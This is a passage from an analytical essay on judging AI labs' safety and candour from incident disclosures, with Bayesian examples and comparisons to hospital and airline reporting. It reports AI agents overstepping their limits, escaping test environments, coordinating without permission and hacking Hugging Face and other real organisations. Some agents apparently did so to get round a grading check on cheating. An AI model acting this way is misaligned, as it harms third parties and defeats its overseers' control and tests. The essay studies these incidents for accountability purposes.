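The number of incidents at each lab looks like evidence of that kind. But outsiders usually see only the incidents that somebody detects and then reports:

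**known incidents = actual incidents × share detected × share of those reported**

Suppose one lab has 4 incidents a year and outsiders learn of 90% of them, while another has 10 and outsiders learn of 20%. On average, outsiders will learn of 3.6 incidents a year at the first lab and 2 at the second. The first will look nearly twice as dangerous, even though the second has two and a half times as many incidents.

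American hospitals illustrate how many incidents can be lost at each step. The inspector general of the US health department identified patients who had been harmed in hospital, then asked the hospitals what they had recorded. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that the survey covered 266 harm events at 154 hospitals. The hospitals had failed to capture 49% of the events, and the inspectors couldn't tell whether they had captured another 16%. The inspector general's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* explains that many staff did not consider the missing events to be harm, often because their hospitals defined harm narrowly.

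Even fewer events reached the authorities. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 events they had definitely captured, and HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that they had reported 5. If hospitals caught reportable events about as often as other events, officials learned of at most one in six reportable events.

Counts can also rise because people look harder. Hospitals captured 14% of harm events in 2012, according to HHS OIG, and at least 35% by the later survey. If the two figures are comparable, hospitals would have recorded more than twice as much harm even if patients had been as safe as before. AI labs have had good reason to search their records since July 2026, so a rise in known incidents over the following year could partly reflect those searches.

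Independent databases of AI incidents don't solve the problem. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* notes that the best-known ones depend on voluntary submissions from the public and often lack the details needed to learn from an incident. The number of entries for a lab partly reflects how many people use its products and how much journalists write about it. A break-out during an internal test may never appear in these databases.

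### Do more reports mean better safety?

The idea that a high count can be a good sign comes largely from a study of drug errors in hospitals. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Edmondson (1996) expected better-led units to make fewer errors. For six months, medical investigators looked for errors in eight units at two hospitals by reading patients' charts, visiting daily and collecting confidential reports. Staff separately filled in a survey about their managers and colleagues.

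The detected error rate ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per 1,000 patient days and was higher in units whose staff rated their leadership more highly. Its correlation with ratings of the nurse manager's coaching was 0.74. A second researcher, who had seen neither the survey nor the error figures, observed the units and ranked them by how openly staff discussed mistakes. That ranking closely matched the error rates, with one unit out of place. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient described feeling "on trial".

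The correlation between coaching and errors was 0.79 for errors known only because somebody volunteered them, but 0.31 and not statistically significant for errors that also showed up in the charts. Units with good leadership therefore seem to have been more willing to report errors. But the study covered only eight units, and it doesn't show that the open units were safer, because Edmondson could not separate actual errors from detected ones.

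Construction provides more direct evidence, because researchers could compare two records of the same injuries. *Construction Workers' Reasons for Not Reporting Work-Related Injuries* (Moore, Cigularov and colleagues, 2013) describes earlier research that compared 37 construction companies' official injury logs with insurance records. Companies with a poor safety climate left significantly more injuries out of their logs, so a ranking based on the logs alone would have made them look safer than they were. In the paper's own survey, 36 of 135 workers admitted they had failed to report an injury. Most of them had thought it too small to matter, but a quarter were afraid of not being hired again.

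Researchers can test whether high reporting is a reliable sign of safety by checking whether hospitals that report more also have better results for patients. England has the data for this because its hospitals send incident reports to one national system. *Trends in healthcare incident reporting and relationship to safety and quality data* (Hutchinson, Young and colleagues, 2009) found that hospitals with more reports had a better safety culture, according to their staff, and better ratings for managing risk, but did not have lower death rates.

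In *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015) repeated the exercise with 148 hospital trusts after reporting had become far more common. The correlation between a trust's reporting rate and its death rate, adjusted for how ill its patients were, was −0.01. Trusts that reported more didn't have noticeably more satisfied patients. The paper's summary says that these trusts faced fewer legal claims, but the correlation was −0.15 and not statistically significant. Howell and colleagues conclude that nobody should use reporting rates to judge a hospital's safety. Reporting and safety could still be related, because a hospital's overall death rate is only weakly related to the number of deaths it could have avoided.

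Some studies find the opposite of Edmondson's pattern. *The relationship between psychological safety, patient safety culture, and work engagement* (Hata, Nitta and colleagues, 2026) examined one Japanese university hospital. Departments where staff felt safe to speak up had fewer incidents per employee, with a strong standardised association of −0.67. The study counted only incidents that affected a patient, not near misses, and the hospital's staff already reported incidents actively. Where nearly everyone reports, differences in the count are more likely to reflect differences in what happened. However, the staff survey came after the incidents, so a run of bad incidents may have lowered morale in some departments.

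*Psychological safety and patient safety* (Montgomery, Chalili et al., 2025) reviewed nine studies of this kind. Five found a significant relationship, but the measures and directions varied so much that the review drew no clear conclusion.

*Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang, Flight Safety Foundation, 2000) compared large American airlines between 1990 and early 1996. Airlines with more non-fatal incidents had a slightly lower risk of passenger deaths (a correlation of −0.10), and the negative correlation was stronger for serious non-fatal accidents (−0.34). Differences in reporting can't easily explain the second figure, since an airline would struggle to hide a serious accident, but it may well be due to chance because there were so few large airlines and fatal crashes.

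A long list of minor incidents should barely change an outsider's estimate of an AI lab's safety in either direction, though it is modest evidence of the lab's candour. A serious incident that would have become public anyway is more useful for judging competence, because its presence on the list depends little on the lab's willingness to report.

### How far one incident should move an estimate

Even a perfectly reported incident is only one event. Statisticians often model rare events with a Poisson distribution, which assumes that they occur independently at some average rate. The outsider doesn't know the rate, and can describe that uncertainty with a gamma distribution, written Gamma(a, b), whose mean is a/b. The update is then simple addition:

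**new mean rate = (a + number of incidents) ÷ (b + years observed)**

An outsider who starts with a Gamma(2, 2) prior expects 1 incident a year, about as firmly as someone who has watched the lab for two years and seen two incidents. If one incident then occurs in six months, the new mean is (2 + 1) ÷ (2 + 0.5), or 1.2 a year. If none occurs, it is 2 ÷ 2.5, or 0.8. The change is small because the outsider already expected a 36% chance of at least one incident in those six months.

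The result depends on how much the outsider knew beforehand. All three of these starting estimates have a mean of 1 a year.

| Starting estimate | After no incidents in six months | After one | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma(0.5, 0.5), very unsure | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Gamma(2, 2) | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Gamma(20, 20), long record | 0.98 | 1.02 | 1.12 |

Frontier labs have short records, so an outsider should be closer to the first two rows than to the third. But incidents count separately only if they are independent. The three break-ins Anthropic found followed from one contractor's mistake, so they are closer to one incident than to three.

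The formula also assumes that the outsider learns of every incident. If outsiders learn of only some, the years observed should be multiplied by the fraction they learn of. With the same Gamma(2, 2) start, six quiet months lower the estimate from 1 incident a year to 0.82 at a lab that reveals 90% of its incidents, but only to 0.95 at a lab that reveals 20%. One known incident in those six months raises the estimate to 1.22 for the open lab and 1.43 for the secretive one, because the secretive lab has probably had others.

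Incidents per year may be the wrong measure, because a lab that runs a larger number of dangerous tests has more chances for one to go wrong. Beth Barnes of METR, whom Astral Codex Ten quotes, argued that OpenAI deserved credit for testing the hacking ability of models that rarely refuse requests. The public needs to know what such models can do, and OpenAI could have avoided the risk by not running the tests. A lab with 2 incidents in 500 such tests has a rate of 0.4%, while a lab with 1 incident in 50 tests has a rate of 2%. Outsiders seldom know how many tests a lab runs, so they should be slow to conclude that a lab with more incidents is more careless.

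Chance alone can make one airline look more dangerous than its rivals for a decade. From 1987 to 1996, the passenger death risk on USAir was about five times that on its main American rivals. Barnett and Wang calculated that if all these airlines had been equally safe, there was an 11% chance that the unluckiest would have done as badly. In the previous decade, USAir's risk had been about a fifth of its rivals'. One or two break-ins can't establish that an AI lab is worse than others when 8.6 million flights couldn't establish that about an airline, so outsiders need to know how the incident came about.

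### When a single incident should count for more

The update from 1 to 1.2 applies when an incident was roughly as likely as the outsider thought. It would be far too small if the lab had called the incident nearly impossible.

Suppose a lab says there is a 0.1% chance a year that a model will escape from its test environment. An outsider gives a 90% chance that the lab is right and a 10% chance that it has misunderstood its own safeguards and the true figure is 10% a year. A model then escapes within the year. The escape was 100 times more likely if the lab was wrong, so the odds that the lab was right fall from 9:1 to 9:100, a probability of about 8%. The outsider's estimate of the yearly risk rises from about 1.1% to 9.2%.

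Such a failure also casts doubt on the lab's other assurances, especially if the same team produced them by the same methods. A lab that had estimated a 30% chance of escape would lose much less credibility as a judge of its own systems, though an outsider might ask why it had gone ahead. Alexander makes a similar point about OpenAI's Sam Altman, who described the Hugging Face break-in as the first security incident he had felt viscerally. Writers on AI risk had predicted something like it for years, and Alexander would have trusted him more if Altman had said he expected it.

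A lab could warn about every conceivable disaster and then claim to have foreseen the one that happened, so a warning deserves credit only if it was specific and the lab acted on it.

In judging the lab, the amount of harm should count for less than people tend to assume. If one in ten break-ins of a certain kind destroys the victim's data, the lab's safeguards were equally poor in all ten cases. An outsider should judge the safeguards by what usually follows from such a failure, not by what happened this time.

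### Bad luck, weak competence or weak commitment

Four questions help to separate the possible causes.

| Question | Bad luck | Weak competence | Weak commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Were there earlier warnings? | None that stood out at the time | Yes, but they didn't reach the right people | Yes, and leaders went ahead anyway |
| Who found the incident? | The lab, quickly | The victim, or the lab much later | The lab could have known but had chosen not to monitor |
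| Did the lab leave out a known safeguard? | No | It believed the safeguard was working | Yes, to save time or money |
| Did rivals under the same pressure avoid it? | No, or only by chance | Yes, through better engineering | Yes, by accepting delays |

An incident can have more than one of these causes, and hindsight makes warnings hard to judge. A large lab's monitoring may produce thousands of alerts, and after any incident a few of them will look like clear predictions of it. A warning is strong evidence against the lab only if similar alerts were usually right, or if somebody recognised its importance and said so. The warning signs in May didn't reach the OpenAI leaders who needed them, which suggests weak competence more than weak commitment, though the failure would look worse if those leaders had known.

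Who found the incident, and how quickly, mostly reflects the lab's competence. Hugging Face announced the July break-in before OpenAI did, and Anthropic found its own cases only months later, so neither OpenAI nor Anthropic does well on this measure. Slow discovery can also reflect weak commitment if the lab had repeatedly refused to pay for better monitoring.

A missing safeguard is the best evidence about a lab's commitment, provided the lab knew the safeguard was needed. Suppose an outsider starts by thinking that bad luck, weak competence and weak commitment are equally likely to have caused the incident. The outsider also thinks that labs knowingly skip a safeguard to save time in 5% of incidents caused by bad luck, 15% of those caused by weak competence and 60% of those caused by weak commitment. After learning that the lab did this, the outsider should put the chance of weak commitment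 at 60 ÷ (5 + 15 + 60), or 75%, and the chance of bad luck at about 6%.

Labs also switch off some safeguards for good reasons. OpenAI had removed the filters that normally stop its models from pursuing dangerous hacking, because a test of hacking ability would otherwise have measured the filters instead of the models' ability. A lab committed to safety can do the same, but it will strengthen the barriers around the test to make up for the missing filters. Leaving those barriers weak to finish sooner is evidence of weak commitment.

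In July, commentators disagreed about how OpenAI compared with its rivals. Alexander says the more common view was that all the labs were about equally reckless and OpenAI was unlucky to be first. The writer Fiora Starlight argued instead that OpenAI had repeatedly trained its models in ways that produced this kind of trouble, while Anthropic had avoided anything as serious.

Having the first incident is by itself weak evidence that a lab is less careful than its rivals. If four labs are equally careful, each has a 25% chance of having the first incident. If one has incidents at twice the rate of the other three, its chance is 2 in 5, or 40%. Being first therefore favours the higher rate by a likelihood ratio of only 40/25, or 1.6. OpenAI was the first lab to disclose a break-in, but Anthropic's had happened months earlier. A rival's clean record counts against a lab only if the rival ran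 similar tests and checked what its models had done.

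## The lab's own account of the incident

The facts in a lab's account of an incident are mostly evidence about its competence and commitment, while how the lab publishes them is evidence about its candour.

### What to check

Outsiders should begin by checking who disclosed the incident first. A lab gives up a good chance of keeping an incident secret when it reports one that nobody else knows about. It gives up much less by speaking up after the victim has gone public, because somebody may soon trace the incident to the lab anyway.

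A long delay between discovering an incident and publishing it mostly reflects a lack of candour, while slow discovery mostly reflects weak competence. If a lab notices a break-in within three days but waits three months to announce it, it should explain why.

Victims need to hear about an incident sooner than the public does, because they may have to replace passwords or look for damage. A lab that announces the incident publicly before trying to reach them has put its reputation ahead of their security.

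Every account leaves something out, sometimes for a good reason. Publishing details of an unfixed software flaw would help criminals, and naming a victim may harm them further. An omission looks worse if it protects only the lab, or if the lab doesn't release the information once the reason for withholding it has gone.

Early accounts of a complicated incident usually contain mistakes, so a later correction isn't a bad sign in itself. The lab should date the correction and explain what the earlier account got wrong. OpenAI put dated updates at the top of its first statement about the Hugging Face break-in. By contrast, Hugging Face, the victim, once quietly edited its own account to make clear that the agents had entered a customer's application at Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, and not Modal's own systems, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives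 us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026).

### When silence is bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman (*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*) and Paul Milgrom (*Good News and Bad News*) separately explained why an audience should often read silence as bad news. Both considered a seller who knows how good a product is and can prove it, but can't get away with lying.

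The same argument applies to labs. Suppose labs have scores from 0 to 100 for how well they contain their models, spread evenly over that range, and each lab can publish proof of its score. If outsiders assume that a silent lab is average, they give it a 50, and every lab with a higher score gains by publishing. The labs that remain silent then average 25, so outsiders lower their estimate, and the labs between 25 and 50 now gain by publishing too. This continues until every lab except the worst has published, so outsiders can assume that any lab still silent has a score near 0.

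The argument holds only if publishing does the lab little harm beyond the bad news itself, outsiders can detect lies, and they know that the lab has something to publish. The last condition often doesn't hold after an incident. Ronald Dye, an accounting scholar, showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) that some of those with bad news will stay silent when outsiders think a silent party may have no information to disclose. A lab with bad news can then be mistaken for one with no news.

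Let *p* be the probability that a lab knows its score, and *t* the score below which a lab that knows it keeps quiet. The silent group contains labs that don't know their scores, which average 50, and labs hiding a score below *t*, which average *t*/2. A lab exactly at *t* neither gains nor loses by publishing, so *t* must equal the average for the whole silent group:

**t = [(1 − p) × 50 + p × (t ÷ 100) × (t ÷ 2)] ÷ [(1 − p) + p × (t ÷ 100)]**

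If 100 of 200 labs know their scores, the answer is about 41. That is the average across the 100 labs that don't know their scores (averaging 50) and the 41 that are hiding a bad score (averaging about 21).

| Chance that a lab knows its score | Labs that know it stay silent below | Share of silent labs that are hiding a score |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 47 | 11% |
| 50% | 41 | 29% |
| 90% | 24 | 68% |
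| 99% | 9 | 90% |

A lab's silence about incidents is weak evidence against it if it probably hasn't looked for them, and strong evidence if it almost certainly has. Before 23 July 2026, Anthropic said nothing about its models' break-ins because it didn't know about them, but outsiders couldn't have told it apart from a lab that knew and kept quiet.

Outsiders can usefully ask any lab what records it has searched and how. A lab that announces a thorough search and then reports nothing has made a claim that a victim or former employee could later disprove. But a lab can stay ignorant on purpose. Arnold and Llerena similarly warn that if the law requires a company to report only what its risk assessments reveal, and sets no minimum standard for them, the company has a reason to assess less rigorously or not at all.

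### OpenAI's account

During a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's models escaped their isolated environment, cooperated without permission, and broke into Hugging Face, several accounts on other services, and parts of OpenAI's own network. The timeline below combines OpenAI's statements with two articles about its technical report: Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

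| Date in 2026 | What happened | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission | August |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff let the test continue | August |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, makes repairs, then resumes testing | August |
| 9–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face | 16 July, from Hugging Face |
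| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer | August |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate | Late July, from press reports |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack | August |
| 21 July | OpenAI names itself | The same day |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, mentions that the company had also reported the attack to law enforcement.

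OpenAI seems to have been unaware of its role at that point, since on 17 July it asked whether the attack had affected its own data. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that OpenAI realised it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. These details reflect poorly on OpenAI's monitoring but help its reputation for candour, because it went public about a day after making the connection.

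The first statement was accurate on the main point but flattering to OpenAI in places. OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That fits the alert of 19 July, but a hurried reader could have concluded that OpenAI caught the attack, when Hugging Face had detected and stopped it several days earlier. OpenAI acknowledges this later in the same statement.

The statement's most serious omission was the earlier warnings. Its writers may not have known about the May observations. But OpenAI's security team had opened an incident over the same software service only 16 days before, so the company already knew some of this history.

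Outsiders noticed how little OpenAI had disclosed. In *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, Forlini (2026) quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, calling for far more detail so that others could learn from the incident. John Schulman, a co-founder who had left the company, wanted a detailed transcript. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists on 23 July that the investigation was ongoing, and the next day the company promised a technical report without giving a date. On 28 July it added seven bullet points to its statement, alongside a 23-page report from Hugging Face.

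Five weeks after its first statement, OpenAI published a 37-page account containing much that counted against it, including the May observations and the June alert. The June alert is more damaging. OpenAI had an innocent explanation for the May observations, since the team that saw the activity then wasn't the one that handled the incident in July. But in June, the responders responsible for such alerts traced the activity to agents communicating without permission, and staff still decided the test could continue. An outsider who had blamed poor communication between teams should now also doubt how well OpenAI's staff judged danger when they saw it.

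OpenAI published a shorter blog post on the same day as the technical report. In the report, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the post, it wrote that they "should have", accepting more of the blame. But the post leaves out the decision in June to continue the test.

OpenAI also changed its explanation of the agents' motive. In July it wrote that they had broken into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. In August it said that most of them already had the answers, and continued because they wrongly believed the grading software would check how they had found them. The August post doesn't present this as a correction, but the difference matters to anyone judging the models, because the agents were trying to get around a check on cheating, which goes beyond the ordinary cheating of looking up answers.

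Forlini notes that OpenAI hadn't published the instructions it gave the models, and that its report was almost all text, while Hugging Face's contained code and evidence from its systems. OpenAI might reasonably have withheld code for security reasons, but security is a less convincing reason to withhold the instructions.

OpenAI's record on telling victims is mixed. It notified Hugging Face promptly once it knew. On 28 July it disclosed that its models had also used accounts on four other services during the attack, plus a few more during other tests, and promised to notify the services' owners. It said its review so far had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face break-in. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that by 30 September OpenAI had notified 100 outside organisations, and that intrusions into government websites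 in Australia and the United States had come to light.

The July statement may have been true, since OpenAI had limited it to the review so far and the 100 notices included cases in which a model had merely disrupted a website. Still, an outsider who took it as an estimate of the total damage would have been badly wrong. It is sensible to treat a lab's first count after any incident as a minimum.

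In *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, thezvi credits OpenAI with disclosing separate alignment problems in an internal model on 20 July, the day before it named itself as the lab involved in the incident. Hugging Face's announcement had put no pressure on OpenAI to disclose those problems, so the disclosure is better evidence of candour than its statement the next day.

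### Anthropic's account and its correction

No victim had announced the incidents before Anthropic disclosed them. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July because of OpenAI's disclosure. It stopped all its hacking tests that day, and by the next day it had found all three incidents among 141,006 test runs. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. Two of the three organisations hadn't noticed anything, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

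| Interval | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| From break-in to discovery | About 11 days | About three months for the earliest of the first three, about seven for the fourth |
| From discovery to telling the main victims | A day or less | Three days |
| From discovery to publication | One day | Six days for the first three, at least nine for the fourth |
| From first account to fuller account | 36 days | 41 days |

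Both companies published quickly once they knew. Anthropic took much longer than OpenAI to notice, but no victim had alerted it.

In its July account, Anthropic was candid about many facts. It described what each model had done and listed precautions that it and its testing partner, Irregular, could have taken. It attributed the open internet connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies and wrote that it was approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible.

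Anthropic's diagnosis was less careful. It blamed a "harness and operational failure" more than the models' alignment. (A harness is the software that runs a model and connects it to tools.) The instructions had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, so on this view the models attacked real organisations because they believed them to be imaginary. This explanation made the incidents look better than OpenAI's, and Anthropic ended the post by comparing them. It pointed out that it had found its cases itself, that its models had used an open path and hadn't needed to break out, that the failure was mainly operational, and that its newest model had stopped when it realised the target was real.

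On 9 September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, and withdrew its earlier diagnosis. The first search, which relied on AI agents, had missed a set of records that staff came across in August while preparing material for an outside investigation by METR. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million records. An automated scan selected 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those for signs of similar conduct. Claude found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

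Anthropic now thought the models had been misaligned in two ways, by interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on and by pursuing their task recklessly. To test whether Claude Mythos 5 had really believed it was in a simulation, researchers restarted it from various points in the incident and changed what it saw. Making the environment look more real barely changed what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies that saw a single piece of evidence without the preceding events were much more likely to recognise it as a sign of a real system. The company concluded that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on what the model had written.

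The September findings also undermined the July claim about the newest model. When researchers reran that incident, the model continued its attack in most of the runs, so it may have stopped originally by luck. Two later models did better, taking severely harmful actions about 30% of the time in a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. But Anthropic cautioned that the results might not carry over to real conditions.

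There are good reasons to give Anthropic credit for the correction. It was specific, made the company look worse, and explained both mistakes. Anthropic could have added the fourth incident to the list without changing the diagnosis, and few outsiders would have had the data to challenge it.

There are also reasons not to give Anthropic too much credit. METR was about to examine the same records with wide access, so it might well have found the fourth incident and rejected the diagnosis. All the known errors in the July account also favoured Anthropic. The company counted too few incidents, dated the earliest one too late, and described its models in general, and the newest one in particular, too favourably. Honest mistakes made in a hurry should sometimes make a lab look worse than it was. Four errors in the same direction don't prove bad faith, especially as some share a cause, but they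 suggest that Anthropic accepted a comforting explanation too readily.

An attentive reader could have doubted the diagnosis in July from the facts in the post. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised in all four of its runs that its target was real and had carried on each time, which a false belief about a simulation can't explain. Outsiders can give considerable weight to the events a lab reports against its own interest, and much less to its interpretation of them.

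By a rough estimate, Anthropic should get only modest credit for its account. Suppose 40% of candid labs and 60% of less candid ones would have published such a flattering first diagnosis, a likelihood ratio of about 0.67. Of the labs that published one, suppose 50% of the candid ones and 20% of the others would have withdrawn it as openly as Anthropic did, a ratio of 2.5. Multiplying the two ratios gives about 1.7, which raises a 50% estimate that the lab is candid to about 63%. An outsider who thinks METR's investigation left Anthropic little choice but to withdraw the diagnosis should use a second ratio closer to 1.

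Outsiders should judge Anthropic's competence separately. Its first search missed an incident, and its tests before release hadn't revealed misalignment this severe. But its second search was much larger, which counts in its favour and makes its later silence about further cases stronger evidence that there were none.

### Meta, Google and the UK AI Security Institute

Axios reports that Meta and Anthropic both announced in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack that their models had hacked real systems during testing. In September, the Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini model had broken into three companies.

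Disclosures that come later in such a series are weaker evidence of candour. By August, two of Meta's competitors had already admitted to similar incidents, so another admission was less shocking and discovery by somebody else was more likely. Admitting an incident was even easier for Google. A delay could mean that a lab was searching carefully, that it was waiting for criticism of the others to die down, or that it hadn't looked until late. To choose between these explanations, outsiders need to know when each lab began its search and when it found the incident, as well as when it published.

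When four competitors report break-ins within about two months, a shared weakness in how labs test their models is a better explanation than unusual carelessness at one of them.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported another incident from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic mentioned this incident but left it out of the September assessment, promising to analyse it later. The total of four therefore covers only incidents in tests built by one partner, and there are at least five known cases involving Claude.

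The institute ran the test and reported the result, so the incident is evidence about the model's behaviour but not much evidence of Anthropic's ability to contain its models or its willingness to report bad news. Anthropic's promised analysis will be a better test of its candour, because this time someone outside the company has a record to check it against.

### Was OpenAI legally required to report?

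State AI safety laws arguably did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. The only reporting category that might have applied covers models that deceive their developers, and Arnold and Llerena think it is unclear whether the incident met all of that category's conditions.

OpenAI's models got past restrictions, but in July nobody outside the company knew whether the models had tried to hide this, and deception by a machine is hard to define. The exception for tests designed to elicit such behaviour arguably didn't apply, since OpenAI was testing hacking ability, not trying to provoke an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena think the higher risk of catastrophe is the hardest condition to meet, because the break-in injured nobody and did little financial damage.

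According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state's government also concluded that the incident fell short of SB 53's reporting threshold. Outsiders would have learned little from a compulsory report anyway, because the laws require little more than a date and a short summary, and OpenAI's first statement already went beyond that.

Arnold and Llerena would base the duty to report an incident on how much officials could learn from it. The duty would cover surprising behaviour, advanced abilities in dangerous fields and security failures, even if no one was harmed. A company could send a brief notice at first and the details once it had the problem under control. They also propose letting companies combine and anonymise some reports, so that the government learns about problems without punishing the firms that look for them.

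A disclosure is more informative when no law requires it, because a lab that had to report would do so whether or not it was candid. If a legal duty led 98% of candid labs and 90% of others to report an incident, the likelihood ratio would be only about 1.1. But a legally voluntary disclosure can still be hard to avoid. Hugging Face had called in law enforcement and held detailed records of the attack, so OpenAI had good reason to expect that somebody would identify its models. If 95% of candid labs and 80% of others would disclose the incident in that position, the ratio is about 1.2.

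The victims in Anthropic's case still hadn't noticed the break-ins months later. Perhaps 50% of candid labs and 25% of others would have searched their records and published what they found, so a candid lab would be twice as likely to do this. Anthropic's disclosure would therefore raise a 50% estimate that it is candid to 67%, while OpenAI's first statement would raise a 50% estimate that OpenAI is candid to only about 54%.

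OpenAI deserves more credit for revealing the warnings of May and June, because the outside investigators it had invited were looking only at 7 to 13 July and were unlikely to find them. But the warnings might have come out in court anyway. Alabama's attorney general had issued a subpoena earlier in the week OpenAI revealed them, and other states had asked the company to preserve its documents.

After the report, California issued its own subpoena. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (CalMatters, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general sued the company in November, arguing that a lack of safeguards had led to the attack. A lab can therefore be sued over an incident that it apparently had no duty to report. This risk makes full disclosure better evidence of a lab's trustworthiness, but it also gives the next lab a reason to keep quiet if its victims haven't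 noticed anything.

Officials' accounts need checking too. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, which announces that the state has joined a group of 15 demanding answers, says OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July. OpenAI says the model was an internal prototype that it never intended to release. Releasing such a model would be a different and probably worse mistake than failing to contain it during a test.

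OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company had opposed the law. The request places very little burden on OpenAI until a stronger law takes effect.

### The questions outsiders wanted answered

In July, Arnold and Llerena listed questions that outsiders still needed answered about the Hugging Face break-in. They took the first four from the AI researcher Stephen Casper. The questions are useful for other incidents too, so the table applies them to both companies' later accounts.

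| Question | OpenAI's answer | Anthropic's answer |
|---|---|---|
| How hard was the test environment to escape? | The models used previously unknown software flaws, but had first reached the internet in May | Not hard, because the internet connection was open |
| What instructions and incentives did the models have? | Exact instructions not published; some tasks may have been impossible | Told they were in a simulation without internet access; one full transcript published |
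| How did the models' safeguards differ from those of public models? | Weaker refusals, and the usual protections and monitoring were off | Usual filters and monitoring off, safety training kept |
| How hard was it to stop the incident? | Repairs in early July failed within days | Nobody noticed while the tests were running |
| How did the lab detect it, and how quickly? | An internal alert, after Hugging Face had gone public | A search of old records, months later |
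| How did the lab respond, and did its monitoring work? | Began stopping the tests on 19 July; its best monitoring wasn't running on them | Stopped all hacking tests on the first day of its review; monitoring had missed the break-ins |
| Had anything similar happened before? | Yes, in May and June | Yes, the January incident, which it found last |
| How quickly did the lab alert the people affected? | Hugging Face within about a day, others over the following weeks | Notices after three days, though one victim took longer to reach |
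| Was the test environment secure enough? | No | No |
| How and when will the lab resume testing? | Some work resumed by late August with compulsory monitoring; the prototype stayed locked away | Partners must meet new requirements before testing unreleased models without the usual safeguards |
| Is any of the harm continuing? | No sign of wider harm to the other services in July, but many more notices followed | Was helping victims with repairs in July; later search found nothing else as serious |
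| What is still uncertain? | Future incidents may not resemble this one | No single cause found, and tests may not predict real behaviour |

By the autumn, both companies had answered most of these questions at least in part, although no law clearly required them to. The main exception is OpenAI's instructions to its models. Arnold and Llerena wanted to know what these were because strong pressure to succeed by any means would make the incident a poor guide to how the models behave elsewhere. If the models broke out without much encouragement, similar incidents are more likely in ordinary use. Anthropic's instructions set no limits on where its models could look, which the company now regards as a mistake that a clearer prompt might have avoided. Outsiders can't yet judge whether OpenAI made the same mistake.

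## What an outside investigation adds

OpenAI and Anthropic described their incidents from records that almost nobody else could read. An outside investigation lets other people read them, which can expose both honest mistakes and facts a lab has hidden. How far outsiders should rely on the result depends on what the lab and the investigators agreed beforehand, so those terms are worth reading before the findings.

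### Terms that decide what a report is worth

The most important term of an outside investigation is who sets the questions. If a lab rules out a subject, the investigators' silence about it has a likelihood ratio of 1, because they would have been silent whatever had happened. Time and depth of access matter almost as much. Investigators given a few days and documents chosen by the lab will mostly find what the lab already knows. They can learn more by searching the lab's systems themselves and talking to staff who don't need a manager's permission to answer.

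Investigators who charge nothing can still be influenced by other rewards from the lab, such as computing power or an invitation to the next investigation. The lab may also have a veto over the report, which lets it stop publication, or a redaction right, which is a contractual power to remove material from an outside evaluator's report. Redactions can leave readers with a conclusion but not the evidence for it.

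To see why hidden redactions do so much damage, suppose investigators would find a serious fault at 20 of 100 careful labs and 60 of 100 careless ones. If they publish everything, 80 careful labs and 40 careless ones get a clean report. A clean report then has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favor of the lab being careful, which raises a 50% estimate that it is careful to 67%.

Suppose that labs quietly delete the fault in half of the bad reports. Then 90 careful labs and 70 careless ones appear to have a clean report, the ratio falls to about 1.3, and the estimate rises only to 56%. If the investigators are allowed to say that the lab removed something important, the edited reports no longer look clean and the ratio returns to 2. The right to disclose redactions is therefore very useful, even to investigators who can't prevent them.

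### When firms choose and pay their auditors

The best evidence that such terms matter comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Polluting plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. They took 473 plants, moved 233 of them to the new system by lottery and left the other 240 in the old one. The new system had four features:

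- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers revisited some plants soon after the audit and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

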